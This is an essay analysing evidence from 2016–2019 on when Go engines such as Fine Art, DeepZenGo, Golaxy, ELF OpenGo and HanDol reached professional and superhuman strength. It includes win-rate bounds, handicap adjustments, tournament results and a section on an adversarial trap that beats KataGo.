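Another reason for caution is that a professional playing at home, with no title or prize at stake, may not try as hard as in a tournament. The figures also come mostly from Tencent, which built the engine and owned the server, and a company choosing which results to publicise will choose good ones. An engine with a true 30% chance of winning each game would win at least five out of six only about 1% of the time, but if it played 20 such series, there would be a 20% chance of at least one result that good. Still, selective reporting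 fits badly with the rest of the record, especially the results of early 2017. The forum thread *60 games of Fine Art* also shared 60 of the game records, so people outside Tencent could study some of the play.

Fast games therefore count here as evidence of strength in fast games. On that basis, Fine Art had reached professional level by 28 November 2016. Its three published games against Jiang and Ke, picked from a much longer record, are too few to rely on, though its two wins in them could put the date at 19 November on a strict reading.

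### March 2017

A week after the Cho match, the Nihon Ki-in announced a new event, the World Go Championship, that would give DeepZenGo the opponents it had lacked. Played in Osaka in March 2017, it brought together the engine and one leading player each from China, South Korea and Japan. The winner's prize was 30 million yen, about $270,000 according to the American Go E-Journal, which gave the professionals good reason to take the event seriously. The games were played without a handicap, and each player had three hours, including overtime.

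CWI's *World Go Championship 2017* shows that DeepZenGo lost to Mi Yuting of China on 21 March and to Park Junghwan on 22 March, then beat Iyama Yuta of Japan on 23 March. DeepZenGo finished third, ahead of Iyama, who lost all three games.

DeepZenGo might have done better with the right komi. In *Zen lost to Mi Yu Ting*, a thread Morawiecki (2017) started on a computer Go mailing list, Kato explained that the team had trained the value network for Chinese rules and a komi of 7.5. The championship used Japanese rules and a komi of 6.5. DeepZenGo played White against Mi, so its evaluation included a point of komi it did not have. Morawiecki noted that late in the game it showed an 84% chance of winning when it was two or three points behind. The one-point difference in komi explains only part of that error.

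For the game against Park, the team set the engine's komi to 5.5, and Kato thought this worked. The engine still lost, from a position Morawiecki considered winning. In the endgame, it treated three of Park's stones as dead when they could not be captured. It then misjudged another group as safe in a seki, a standoff in which neither side can capture the other. Kato later gave the engine two minutes on the same position, and it chose a normal move every time. He suspected that the much deeper search in the real game had led it to a win that did not exist.

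The 1–2 score still counts, because an engine's bugs are part of its strength, but all this suggests that DeepZenGo was not outclassed and did not win its one game by luck. According to Morawiecki, Redmond thought DeepZenGo was already at top professional level, particularly in the opening and middle game.

The quality of the one win is more doubtful, because Iyama dominated Japanese Go but was doing very badly abroad. In the forum thread *World Go Championship 2017*, a user called hyperpape counted one win and five losses for Iyama that year against Park, Ke, Mi and Lee Sedol. But Iyama was still one of the world's leading title winners, and the test doesn't require opponents to be in form.

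DeepZenGo passed the test on 23 March 2017 by the smallest possible margin, one win in three games. An engine with only a 10% chance of winning each game would have a 27% chance of winning at least one of three, so this result needs support from other games.

Some support came three days later, in the last Densei-sen. DeepZenGo and Fine Art, the finalists of that year's UEC Cup, each played an even game in Tokyo against Ichiriki Ryo, a Japanese 7-dan. He was a good choice of opponent because he had just won a tournament restricted to holders of the previous year's Japanese titles (Power, 2017, *The Power Report*).

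DeepZenGo played first, with 30 minutes a side and then 30 seconds a move, and won as White in 162 moves. Uberdude thought it won fairly comfortably, by making trades that simplified the position and kept Ichiriki out of the complicated fighting that suited a human best. Fine Art played Black in the second game, with an hour a side and then a minute a move, and won in 157 moves. This was the first time in the series that the engines had played without a handicap.

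DeepZenGo had now won two of four even games against players who clearly met the standard. If its true chance of winning each game were 10%, it would have won at least two of the four only about 5% of the time. Fine Art had played one slow game and won it, but one game is too few for the test.

DeepZenGo's success depended on its hardware. Kato estimated that the same version would be about one stone weaker on a good gaming PC and two or three stones weaker on a laptop. On the laptop, it would have been no stronger than Zen was in the summer of 2016.

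### The rest of 2017

Later results leave little doubt that DeepZenGo belonged at professional level.

| Date (2017) | Occasion | Opponents | DeepZenGo's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 April | Exhibition game, Tokyo | Fujisawa Rina, holder of the Women's Honinbo title | 1–0 |
| 19–21 June | Mlily Cup, a world championship | Shin Minjun 5p, Wang Haoyang 6p | 1–1 |
| 12 July | Conference in Naples | Chou Chun-Hsun 9p | 2–0 |
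| 5 October | Conference in Banff | Chou Chun-Hsun 9p, Chou Ping-Chiang 6p, Chang Kai-Hsin 5p | 7–0 |

DeepZenGo won all seven of its even games in Banff, its longest unbeaten run against named professionals in the public record. Those wins put a lower bound of 59% on its expected score. Lee and colleagues, who organised the event, report that the engine ran on a single machine with one graphics card, and that they gave it a weaker machine against the two lower-ranked players. All three opponents were Taiwanese professionals, and none was a leading contender for international titles in 2017, so the sweep alone wasn't enough to pass the test.

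Chou Chun-Hsun's games show how much engines improved in a year. Chou beat Zen in July and August 2016 while giving it two stones. A year later, Chou lost twice in Naples without giving any stones, and then lost every game in Banff. Some of the change may be due to hardware, given the missing graphics card in August 2016, but the engine must also have become much stronger to go from losing with two stones to winning every even game. Chou, who had advised the engines for years, told the organisers that the engine was now the adviser.

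CGI also beat Chou 2–0 in Naples. It may well have been at professional level too, but two games against one player are not enough to say so.

### November or March

The date when another engine first reached professional level depends mainly on whether fast games count. If they do, Fine Art was first, on 28 November 2016. If only games at normal tournament speed count, DeepZenGo was first, on 23 March 2017. Accepting Cho Chikun as an opponent would move DeepZenGo's date to 23 November 2016, five days before Fine Art's, but this would mean relaxing the standard for one famous player.

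Fine Art has the better claim to be the first engine after AlphaGo to reach professional level. Its six wins in eight games against Ke and Park are far stronger evidence than DeepZenGo's one win in three against Cho that same month, even with a generous allowance for Fine Art's faster games. It also beat DeepZenGo both times they met at the UEC Cup in March 2017. Fine Art played under its own name on a public server from November on, and its first results in slower games and against other engines were just as good. This weakens the main objection to its claim, which is that most of the evidence came from Tencent.

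Other engines may also have reached professional level. Before the 2017 UEC Cup, Uberdude mentioned rumours of several Chinese engines at that level, including one on Fox called Xing Tian. These rumours can't be tested without results against named professionals. The American Go E-Journal reported that by May, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind rated Fine Art and DeepZenGo at around 9-dan level. He had no obvious reason to overrate competing engines, although 9-dan covers a wide range of strength.

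March 2017 is the fairer date for measuring how long the other engines took to catch up. AlphaGo passed the test in two-hour games against Lee Sedol in March 2016, and DeepZenGo passed it in three-hour games twelve months later. The real delay was probably closer to the eight and a half months between the Lee match and Fine Art's fast games, because Fine Art did not get to play a slow game against a professional until it went to Tokyo.

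## When other engines passed the best humans

Fine Art repeatedly beat Ke Jie in fast games in February and March 2017, before DeepZenGo had passed the test for professional level. The stricter test for superhuman level requires the lower bound on an engine's win rate to be above 50% in even games against the best humans. Between 2017 and 2019, four engines other than AlphaGo played enough games against strong professionals to make this test worth applying.

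| Engine | Dates | Opponents | Terms | Score | Lower bound on those terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine Art | February–March 2017 | Ke Jie | Even, fast | About 13–0 | 75% |
| Fine Art | January 2018 | Professionals | Engine gives two stones | 30–4 | 73% |
| Golaxy | April 2018 | Professionals | Engine is White without komi | 28–2 | 78% |
| ELF OpenGo | April–May 2018 | Four of the world's top 30 | Even, no time limit for the humans | 20–0 | 83% |
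| Golaxy | From 2 May 2018 | Professionals and one amateur | Engine is White without komi | 30–0 | 88% |
| HanDol | December 2018–January 2019 | Five leading South Koreans | Even | 5–0 | 48% |

For the series with a handicap, the bound for even games is higher than the table shows. The table omits KataGo because the claim that it passed the best humans depends on games against another engine, ELF OpenGo.

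### Fine Art in 2017

Ke did well against Fine Art at first. In the forum thread *Ke Jie vs Fine Art* (2017), the user ez4u counted about seven wins for Ke and one for the engine up to 10 February, then about 13 straight wins for the engine from 14 February. According to a comment quoted in the thread, top professionals had won games in the earlier period by killing a very large group of the engine's stones.

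The counts are approximate, since ez4u put a question mark after each. But Fine Art's ten straight wins over Ke, which AI Business (2017) reported on 20 March, are enough to count as passing the best humans. Picking a streak's starting point afterwards makes it look more impressive, but that hardly matters here. If Ke and Fine Art had been equals throughout, the engine would have had about a 1 in 1,600 chance of winning 13 in a row anywhere in 21 games.

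A bigger problem is that these were fast online games against one person. In April, Fine Art played eight games against Chinese professionals on the Fox server. It lost the first to Dang Yifei and won the other seven, according to the thread *FineArt against Chinese pros* (Bohdan, 2017). The lower bound on its win rate in those games is 47%, which just misses the standard. Adding the 13 wins over Ke gives 20 wins in 21 games and raises the bound to 76%.

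That November, the forum user kris (2017) wrote in *FineArt on FoxGo server (almost) unbeatable* that two Fine Art accounts had played almost 3,000 games against 9-dan players, giving them two, three or four stones, and had won more than 52%. Fox has its own ranks, and Synced mentions that Fine Art became the server's first 10-dan, a rank that professionals don't have. Most of the 9-dans were probably strong amateurs, so the result doesn't settle whether Fine Art had passed the best humans. The 52% is also hard to interpret without the win rate at each handicap, which another user asked for.

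Fine Art was therefore probably superhuman in fast games from the middle of February 2017, and the public evidence had appeared by 20 March, less than three months after Master finished its 60 online wins. There is no comparable evidence for slower games. The win over Ichiriki Ryo in Tokyo is only one game, too few to tell whether Fine Art would have passed the test at that speed.

### How large the handicaps were

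Later matches used handicaps that were smaller than their names suggest. Removing komi gives Black a lead of about seven points, or half the value of a stone. Adding a second black stone raises the lead to one and a half stones, and giving White 7.5 points of komi then lowers it to about one.

| Terms | Real size | Elo credited to the engine |
|---|---|---|
| White without komi | Half a stone | 50 |
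| Two stones, but White receives 7.5 komi | One stone | 100 |
| Two stones without komi | One and a half stones | 150 |

The last column uses the cautious value of 100 Elo for each full stone.

### Fine Art gives two stones

Fine Art passed the test much more convincingly in January 2018. The International Go Federation's *Two stones! Fine Art defeated Ke Jie 9P after giving two stones* reports that, after an upgrade on 10 January, it played 34 games against professionals, gave two stones in each and won 30. The article also describes its win over Ke on 17 January, which took only 77 moves. Ke admitted that Fine Art was as strong as he was even when it gave him two stones.

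Winning 30 games out of 34 gives a lower bound of 73% on the win rate, or +169 Elo. The federation doesn't mention komi, but a forum user called WindCaliber later wrote that White had received only half a point. Adding 150 Elo for that handicap raises the bound for even games to +319, or 86%. If White had full komi, the bound for even games is +269, or 82%.

That margin is probably large enough to cover the difference between the opponents in the 34 games, most of whom the federation doesn't name, and the very best players. *Reproducing AlphaZero with ELF*, Tian's slides about ELF OpenGo, gives ratings for the world's third- and thirtieth-ranked players that are only 124 points apart. So Fine Art had passed the test by 17 January 2018, even without its games from the previous year. But these games were again played online, on a server its developer owned, and they were presumably fast.

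In the same announcement, Aja Huang, who helped build AlphaGo and placed its stones in its matches, wrote that Master had beaten him in slow games even when he started with four handicap stones. This is a rare clue to AlphaGo's strength in handicap games, but Huang is a strong amateur, so the result can't be compared directly with Fine Art's.

On 21 November 2018, Li Qincheng, a Chinese 9-dan, beat Fine Art with a two-stone handicap, the day after he beat Ke Jie in the Tencent tournament. Uberdude (2018), in *Li Qincheng beats FineArt taking 2 stones in TWT*, called Li's win over the engine convincing. John Fairbairn, another user in the thread, thought that Black still gave 7.5 komi, which would make the real handicap one stone. He put the time limit at two hours each.

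One loss is weak evidence against 30 wins in 34, because an engine that wins 88% of its games still loses about one in eight. But Li had more time than players usually get on Fox, and more reason to try hard. Uberdude thought Li had also chosen the right kind of game. Fine Art got into a bad early fight in which Li's aim was simple and a human could read out the moves. It never had the chance to catch up slowly through better judgement of the whole board.

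The thread also shows how badly a handicap can affect an engine's forecasts. With a two-stone handicap and 7.5 komi for White, one version of ELF OpenGo gave White a 0.4% chance of winning before the first move, and one Leela Zero network gave 12%. Many engines resign when their estimated chance of winning drops below 5% or 10%, so ELF OpenGo would have resigned at once under an ordinary setting. Fine Art could clearly play on from such positions, but its results at two stones may understate its strength in even games.

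### Golaxy without komi

Golaxy launched on 12 April 2018 and beat Ke Jie in Fuzhou fifteen days later, according to Sixth Tone's *Top Go Player Ke Jie Loses to Made-in-China AI* (2018). It played Black and won after 145 moves against Ke, who was then second in the world. A single game is not enough to meet any of the tests, so the case that Golaxy had passed the best humans depends on the much longer series it played online as White without komi.

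The team's account, *Golaxy Brief Introduction*, gives a score of 28–2 on those terms before the Ke match, with wins over Park Junghwan, Fan Tingyu and Zhou Ruiyang. The lower bound on the win rate is 78%, or +219 Elo, and adding 50 for the missing komi gives +269 for even games, which passes comfortably. Sixth Tone also reports 28 wins in 30 games and lists Park, then the world number one, among the losers, but its figures may well come from the developers too.

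The team reports a score of 40–1 for the games after the Ke match but doesn't state the terms. Outside evidence for these games is better. In *Golaxy vs Top Players 30 Handicap Games*, Hane posted the records of 30 games that Golaxy had played from 2 May as White without komi, against top professionals and one amateur. Golaxy won them all. Soon afterwards, Uberdude reported in the same thread that Xie Ke, a Chinese 5-dan, had beaten Golaxy by killing a group in the endgame. These 31 games are probably among the team's 41, so most or all of the 40–1 series was probably played at this handicap.

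A user called macelee, who had watched most of the games, wrote that Golaxy "never once seems to fall behind". Another user pointed out that the humans had only 20 minutes of main time. So Golaxy's results, like Fine Art's, are strong evidence about fast games but weaker evidence about slow ones.

Golaxy may have had an advantage over other engines in games like these. The team says it trained Golaxy for different komi settings, and that the engine plays to increase its margin in points as well as its chance of winning. An engine that maximizes only its chance of winning often gives points away when it is ahead, so its winning margin isn't informative, but Golaxy's may be. In 2019 it gave two stones to four leading women at the Go Seigen Cup and beat them all, but it beat Li He and Wang Chenxing by only one point, according to the thread *Go Seigen Cup World Women's Championship*. One user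 in the thread believed there was no komi. Two stones may have been close to the right handicap for those two players.

### ELF OpenGo's 20 wins

Facebook's test of ELF OpenGo avoided the main objection to Fine Art's and Golaxy's results. Tian and colleagues recruited four South Korean professionals, who each played five even games against the engine. The ratings come from Tian's slides.

| Player | World rank | Rating | ELF OpenGo's score |
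|---|---|---|---|
| Kim Jiseok | 3 | 3,590 | 5–0 |
| Shin Jinseo | 5 | 3,570 | 5–0 |
| Park Yeonghun | 23 | 3,481 | 5–0 |
| Choi Cheolhan | 30 | 3,466 | 5–0 |

ELF OpenGo ran on a single graphics processor and took 50 seconds a move, enough for about 80,000 playouts. It did not search during its opponent's turn. The humans had no time limit. Games typically took three to four hours, and the longest took more than six. Facebook paid the players and offered them significant extra money for winning. *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo* (Tian and Zitnick, 2018), which announced the first 14 wins on 2 May 2018, reports that the games used Chinese rules and a komi of 7.5.

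The engine made mistakes. Tian and colleagues published its forecasts for eight of the games, and some contain sudden drops where it had overlooked something. One known weakness was the ladder, a long chase across the board in which the attacker threatens capture on every move. Reading a ladder requires following a single line of play many moves ahead, and ELF OpenGo never fully learned to do it. The professionals gained good positions from these errors but couldn't keep them.

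ELF OpenGo's twenty straight wins give a lower bound of 83% on its win rate against the four opponents taken together, equivalent to a 277-point Elo advantage. Their average rating was 3,527, which puts ELF OpenGo at about 3,804 or higher. At 3,804, it would have been expected to beat Kim, the highest-rated of the four, 77% of the time. The two players ranked above Kim would have needed ratings more than 200 points higher than his to bring that figure down to 50%.

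ELF OpenGo therefore passed at a speed that suited the humans, which no earlier engine had done, including AlphaGo. AlphaGo won seven of its eight slow games against Lee Sedol and Ke Jie, which gives a lower bound of 47% on its win rate, even if the different versions that played the two matches are treated as one. Hardly anyone doubts that the 2017 AlphaGo was the stronger player in its slow games, but DeepMind played too few of them to prove it this way.

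Facebook trained this version of ELF OpenGo while it was still changing the code, so nobody can repeat the training exactly. But it released the finished network, so anyone can play against it.

### A rating worked out from ELF OpenGo

Wang and colleagues tried to put ELF OpenGo and KataGo on the same scale as human professionals. They began by assuming that ELF OpenGo, at 80,000 playouts a move, would beat the strongest human at least 90% of the time. In 2022 the top player on goratings.org had 3,845 points. They added 400 points for the win rate, although 90% strictly corresponds to 382:

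3,845 + 400 = 4,245

Facebook's final network was about 150 points stronger than the one that played the professionals, which puts its rating at 4,395. KataGo's 2019 network was slightly stronger than Facebook's final network when both engines used 1,600 playouts. Wang and colleagues assumed that it would match Facebook's network at 80,000 playouts and gave it the same rating.

The 90% is an assumption, and according to a footnote in the paper, 20 wins support only 83%. The starting point of 3,845 is also a problem. ELF OpenGo's opponents had an average rating of 3,527 in 2018, and Shin Jinseo, the number one of 2022, was rated 3,570 when he lost his five games. The statistical bound of 3,804 would put ELF OpenGo slightly below Shin's 2022 rating. This doesn't affect the test, which compares an engine with the best players of its day, but the games alone don't prove a rating of 4,245.

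Another result makes the higher figure more believable. According to Tian's slides, ELF OpenGo also won 27–0 against Taiwanese professionals with only 2,000 playouts a move. Wang and colleagues estimate that going from 1,600 playouts to 80,000 adds about 834 Elo. At that rate, cutting an engine's search from 80,000 playouts to 2,000 would lower its rating by nearly 790. An engine rated 3,804 would have dropped to about 3,020, close to the 2,979 of Ilya Shikshin, Europe's top professional, and would have been unlikely to win 27 games in a row against professionals. The slides don't name the opponents, so they may have been weak, but the result suggests that ELF OpenGo's strength was well above the bound.

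KataGo's estimated rating also depends on the size of its search. If the 2019 network rated 4,395 with 80,000 playouts, the same estimate gives 3,561 with the 1,600 playouts it used in its match against ELF OpenGo, which is about Shin's level in 2018. Using Tian and colleagues' figure of 200 Elo per doubling would lower this to about 3,270. The indirect evidence that KataGo passed the best humans in 2019 therefore holds only for a large search, such as a good machine can run within an ordinary tournament time limit.

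Wang and colleagues rate KataGo's newest network as of 2022 at 4,500 with only 512 playouts. Using the statistical bound instead of their assumed starting point lowers the rating by 441 points to 4,059, which is still more than 200 points above the best human.

### HanDol and Lee Sedol

HanDol played fewer games than the other engines, but against excellent opponents. The South Korean company NHN released it in December 2017, and versions 2.0 and 3.0 each won more than 90% of their games against the previous version, according to *Korean AI 'Handol' VS Chinese AI 'Jueyi'* (Lee, 2020). In a series that began in December 2018, HanDol beat Shin Minjun, Lee Donghoon, Kim Jiseok, Park Junghwan and finally, in January 2019, Shin Jinseo. Shin Jinseo told Aju News that a human opponent can slip at any time but that the engine "basically makes no mistakes".

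A 5–0 score against players like these is still one win short, with a lower bound of 48%.

HanDol later played Lee Sedol, who had announced his retirement in November 2019, saying that he couldn't beat the engines. They played three games that December, and each result set the handicap for the next game. Lee took two stones in the first game. Yeo (2019) reports that HanDol received 7.5 komi, so the real handicap was one stone, and that each side had two hours, then three one-minute overtime periods.

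Lee won in 92 moves. He had practised with a two-stone handicap for about ten days and played more defensively than usual. HanDol had surrounded a large black group, and its estimated chance of winning had risen from around 10% to nearly 30%. Lee's 78th move then attacked three of the surrounding white stones. HanDol miscalculated the sequence and lost them, which freed the black group. Lee said that any professional would have played the move. *Lee Se-dol beats Korean-made AI in 1st round* (Kim, 2019) quotes commentators who also blamed the loss on unusual mistakes by the engine.

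Lee wondered whether HanDol was running on a weaker computer than expected. This seems unlikely, because Uberdude wrote in the thread *Lee Sedol v HanDol* (2019) that it had examined two million playouts at that point. A lack of practice at handicap games is a better explanation. Yeo's article quotes NHN as saying that HanDol had trained only on even games, and a broadcast report included in the article says it had just two months of handicap training.

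HanDol won the second game, which was played without a handicap. Lee took a two-stone handicap again for the third, and HanDol beat him in 180 moves, according to *Go master Lee Se-dol drops to AI player in final career game* (The Korea Times, 2021). Early in this game HanDol again misjudged a position, evaluating a corner group of Lee's as dead when it was not, but it had caught up by about move 100.

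If the even win over Lee counts as a sixth in a row, the bound rises to 54% and HanDol passes. This reading is generous, because Lee was 36, hadn't played an official game since July, and said that a good younger professional might well have beaten HanDol in the third game. The two handicap games are no reason to fail HanDol, since one win and one loss are compatible with almost any strength.

HanDol was probably superhuman in even games by January 2019, but its games don't quite prove it. The broadcast report gave it a rating of 4,500, against 3,696 for Shin Jinseo, a lead that would mean winning 99% of even games. That rating can't have come from results against humans, because HanDol had won every even game in the series and an Elo rating can't be calculated from a perfect score. It may have come from games between versions of HanDol, and such games tend to exaggerate progress. NHN claimed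 only that HanDol was better than the AlphaGo of 2016 and behind AlphaGo Zero.

### Superhuman engines and unusual play

In all these results, people played more or less normal Go. The program that Wang and colleagues trained to trap KataGo plays very differently. It won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 playouts a move, a setting at which they estimate KataGo is much stronger than any human. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% until just before it lost its ring-shaped group, often until only one move before.

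A person can also do this. Kellin Pelrine, an expert player who co-wrote the paper, studied the program's games and then won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo account on the KGS server. He also won after giving it nine handicap stones. Asia Economy's *Human Imagination* reports 14 wins in 15 games against a Go engine.

Other engines share KataGo's weakness. The program won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo without having trained against either. Human players using the same method did better, and Wang and colleagues list ELF OpenGo, Fine Art and Leela Zero among the engines these players have beaten. Two of those three engines passed the superhuman test above.

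KataGo's developers tried to fix the problem by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the trap was already under way. The original attacking program then lost all 50 of its games against a newer KataGo network, even though that network used only 32 playouts. The trap had become harder to set, but it still worked after the attacking program was trained further. That program then won 47% of its games against the same network at 4,096 playouts and 17.5% at 100,000.

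The engines were still superhuman against the professionals they played. Ke Jie, Park Junghwan and Shin Jinseo were trying to win, and with few exceptions they lost. Pelrine's wins don't make him a stronger player than these professionals, but they show that "superhuman" describes an engine's results against a certain group of opponents at a certain time. The best professionals of 2018 didn't know about the trap. If one of them learned it today and played the 2018 version of Fine Art, Fine Art might well lose.

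If every handicap win measured general strength, Pelrine's nine-stone win would mean that he is many stones stronger than KataGo. A handicap win measures general strength only if the winner played better Go all over the board. It is reasonable to think Fine Art and Golaxy did, because they beat dozens of different professionals in different ways.

Most of the human players also had little chance to find a weakness. ELF OpenGo's opponents got five games each, and HanDol's first five opponents got one each. Handicap matches are still a popular way to test engines. PR Newswire's *Beyond AlphaGo, Can AI Earn Trust Even in Human Context?* (2026) announced seven such games in Seoul for 14 April 2026, each against a different Korean professional. That format can measure an engine's strength in normal play, but it is a poor way to look for weaknesses. To find them, the same few players would need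 many games against one unchanging version, and time to study the records between games.

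## Which engine led in the tournaments of 2016 and 2017

By the end of March 2017, Fine Art had repeatedly beaten the world's best player in fast games. AlphaGo was the only other engine to have done so. That August, Fine Art finished third in a tournament of twelve engines. A tournament compares only the engines that enter it, over a day or two, so its results can differ from the order in which engines first reached a fixed standard, such as professional level.

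An engine can win a tournament without having reached a given standard of play. Zen won the UEC Cup in March 2016, when it still took three handicap stones against a professional. An engine can also be the first to reach a standard and later fall behind. Tournament games help establish the order in which engines reached a standard only if some entrants have also played strong humans, since otherwise nobody knows how good the winner was.

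### The 9th UEC Cup

Zen began 2016 as the leading engine. According to *Hundred and nineteenth KGS Computer Go Tournament*, it won the January tournament on the KGS server, followed by DolBaram and DarkForest. DarkForest had a winning position against Zen but ran out of time.

The UEC Cup of 19 and 20 March 2016 had 32 entrants, including GNU Go, an old free engine that played as a guest. The first day had seven rounds. That evening Hiroshi Yamashita, whose engine Aya came fourth, posted the leading scores and some of the losses in *UEC cup 1st day result* (Yamashita, 2016).

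| Place after the first day | Engine | Score | Losses reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CGI | 7–0 | None |
| 2 | Crazy Stone | 6–1 | Zen |
| 3 | Zen | 6–1 | CGI |
| 4 | Aya | 6–1 | Not given |
| 5 | Gonanza | 5–2 | Not given |
| 6 | Ray | 5–2 | Not given |
| 7 | DolBaram | 5–2 | Ray, CGI |
| 8 | DarkForest | 5–2 | Zen, Crazy Stone |

The top sixteen played a knockout the next day, and the order changed completely. Zen beat DarkForest in the final (Uberdude, 2016, *Darkforest and Zen 3 stones vs Kobayashi Koichi 9p*). CGI won two games, lost two and finished sixth, according to the developers' history on the CGI Lab website.

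The engine that won every game on Saturday came sixth on Sunday, and the one that came eighth on Saturday reached Sunday's final. Neither result is very surprising, since even an engine that wins 80% of its games usually fails to win a four-round knockout. Zen is the best candidate for the strongest entrant because it finished in the top three on both days, but CGI had beaten it in their one reported game.

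The engines also ran on different hardware. Zen and Crazy Stone ran their neural networks without a graphics processor, while CGI used four graphics processors and 40 processor threads. Extra hardware didn't always help. In Yamashita's own tests at one second a move, Aya played worse with 16 threads than with eight.

All of the top eight except possibly DolBaram used neural networks to suggest moves. CGI's developers had added theirs in December 2015, before DeepMind published its paper on AlphaGo. CGI still lacked a value network, which the team didn't start developing until August 2016.

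The smaller events on KGS are a poor guide to which engine led because so few engines entered. Computer-go.info lists 18 of them between January 2016 and November 2017, some on smaller boards and none with more than eight entrants. Zen won 13 and Aya won the other five, including four in a row from September to December 2016. Aya was surely not the stronger engine that autumn, when DeepZenGo won a game against Cho Chikun, so Zen probably did not enter those events.

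### Fine Art's first tournament

Fine Art played its first tournament at the 10th UEC Cup, on 18 and 19 March 2017. China Daily's *Chinese AI wins computer Go tournament* (2017) and computer-go.info both give the number of entrants as 30, but Power counted 29 programs from six countries. The extra entrant may have been GNU Go, added to make the number even. The rules of the successor event, AI Ryusei, add GNU Go to the preliminaries for this purpose when the number of entrants is odd.

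Fine Art won all 11 of its games at the 10th UEC Cup, seven in the preliminaries and four in the knockout. *Games from 10th UEC Cup* (Uberdude, 2017) reports that it beat Crazy Stone in the third round, the Japanese engines Maru, AQ and Rayn in the next three, and DeepZenGo in the seventh. On the second day it beat DolBaram, then Rayn again, and then DeepZenGo again in the final. Each round lasted at most an hour, so each engine had no more than about 30 minutes.

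Power called the final a convincing win, and DeepZenGo's developer, Hideki Kato, agreed. In a message that Uberdude copied into *Games from 10th UEC Cup*, Kato wrote that DeepZenGo had run on a server with four powerful graphics cards and was "easily beaten by Fine Art". Tencent didn't publish what hardware Fine Art used. Organisers had once made entrants bring their own computers, which could draw no more than 1,000 watts. By 2017 an engine could play from a remote machine, and Uberdude didn't know if any power limit still applied.

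Fine Art was probably stronger than DeepZenGo, because it had already done far better against top professionals. Its two wins over DeepZenGo are weak evidence by themselves, since an equal engine would win both games one time in four. Its nine wins over other entrants add little, because DeepZenGo also beat most of the engines it met.

The result was awkward for the World Go Championship, which began two days later with DeepZenGo as the only engine. A forum user, Shoreline, reported that Chinese media were asking whether DeepZenGo should represent AI there. DeepZenGo passed the test for professional level at that event, in slow games that Fine Art had no chance to play. DeepZenGo therefore has an early date for reaching that level at tournament speed partly because it was invited.

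The Nihon Ki-in lists Ray in third place under its earlier name, Rayn. Rayn combined the open-source engine Ray with a version of it to which another developer had added a neural network.

### CGI catches up

At the Computer Olympiad in Leiden, the Netherlands, in the first week of July 2017, Zen won gold on the full-sized board, CGI won silver, and the French engine GoLois came third of five. Chessprogramming wiki's *20th Computer Olympiad 2017* gives no game scores, so Zen's margin is unknown. CGI finished ahead of Zen on both smaller boards, 13-by-13 and 9-by-9. Those results were a sign that CGI had improved, though they don't measure strength at ordinary Go, where there is far more to judge outside the local fighting.

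Much of CGI's improvement probably came from its new value network, which Wu, Wu and colleagues (2017) describe in *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go*. AlphaGo's first value network estimated the chance of winning only at a komi of 7.5. CGI's estimated it for 41 komi values at once, at one-point intervals from −12.5 to 27.5, and also estimated which side would own each point on the board.

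To train it, the team had an earlier network play 30 million games against itself and continued each game until the ownership of every point was clear. If Black finished seven points ahead on the board, the game counted as a win for Black at every komi below seven and a loss at every komi above it, so the network learned from the margin as well as the winner. An engine using the new network and its ownership estimates won 67.6% of its games against one with an ordinary value network, a lead of about 128 Elo.

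Wu and colleagues could also adjust the komi during a game, which makes an engine that is far ahead or behind more likely to keep playing for points. When CGI gave a baseline engine four handicap stones, it won 18.4% of games with this adjustment and 10.8% without it. These were laboratory tests, and the first public sign of the new CGI's strength came the following month.

### Ordos

The first World AI Go Open took place on 16 and 17 August 2017 in Ordos, Inner Mongolia, China. The International Go Federation's *2017 CITIC Securities Cup, the 1st World AI Go Open* (2017) lists CITIC Securities as the sponsor and the federation as the host. Twelve engines entered, and five preliminary rounds reduced them to eight for a knockout.

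Uberdude posted results after each round in the forum thread *The 1st World AI Go Open 2017* (2017). For the fifth round, the post gives only the pairings, but readers can work out who won from the final standings.

| Engine | Preliminary score | Lost to |
|---|---|---|
| CGI | 5–0 | None |
| Fine Art | 4–1 | CGI |
| DeepZenGo | 3–2 | CGI, Fine Art |
| Tianrang | 3–2 | CGI, DeepZenGo |
| Rayn | 3–2 | Fine Art, CGI |
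| DolBaram | 3–2 | Tianrang, Rayn |
| Leela | 2–3 | Fine Art, DeepZenGo, AQ |
| AQ | 2–3 | Tianrang, Fine Art, DolBaram |

*Power Report (2)* (Power, 2017), in the American Go E-Journal, gives CGI's score as 5–1 and that of Fine Art, which it calls Absolute Art, as 4–1. The 5–1 must be a mistake, because an engine could not play six games in five rounds. The forum's standings give CGI 5–0, and the wins in them add up to 30, the correct total for twelve engines playing five rounds. The two accounts otherwise agree, and both put DeepZenGo third, with losses to CGI and Fine Art.

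Luck partly decided the last places in the knockout. Leela, AQ, GoLois and the Chinese engine Abacus all had two wins, and the organisers broke the tie by adding up each engine's opponents' wins, which put Leela and AQ through. One entrant, Oracle, lost every game and played worse than a beginner with a few months' experience, so playing it gave an engine an easy win but added nothing to its tie-break score.

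After the first day, each of the top six engines had lost only to engines above it in the table, and CGI had beaten both favourites. Power writes that Kato then changed some of DeepZenGo's settings, and credits the changes with the engine's success the next day, but doesn't describe them.

In the quarter-finals, CGI beat Leela, DeepZenGo beat DolBaram, Fine Art beat AQ and Tianrang beat Rayn. CGI then beat Tianrang in the semi-finals. One fight decided the other semi-final, between DeepZenGo and Fine Art. Fine Art, playing Black, moved to rescue two stones that DeepZenGo had nearly captured in the centre, and DeepZenGo attacked the whole group. Uberdude thought at the time that the group would be hard to kill, but it was dead a hundred moves later, and Fine Art was eliminated.

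The final, in which DeepZenGo beat CGI for the title, was also close. Gong and Guo report in *China comes second in first World AI Go Open* that most spectators thought CGI was ahead in the first half, when it killed ten of DeepZenGo's stones, but that it made a serious mistake at move 203. Uberdude also had doubts about that move, and suggested that CGI may have expected to capture three stones later and missed that DeepZenGo could recapture at once.

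### Nine games between three engines

Power wrote that with AlphaGo retired, DeepZenGo could claim to be the world's top Go program. I-Chen Wu, who led the CGI team, told the Chinese news site Sina after the final that Fine Art was "definitely the strongest among the three". He had hoped for third place behind the other two. His praise for Fine Art deserves some weight because his own engine had just beaten it and finished above it, though he may also have been trying to be polite.

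The games at Ordos don't establish which engine was strongest. CGI, DeepZenGo and Fine Art played each other five times there. CGI won two and lost one, DeepZenGo won two and lost two, and Fine Art won one and lost two. CGI had the best record in these games, but DeepZenGo won the tournament because its two wins came on the second day.

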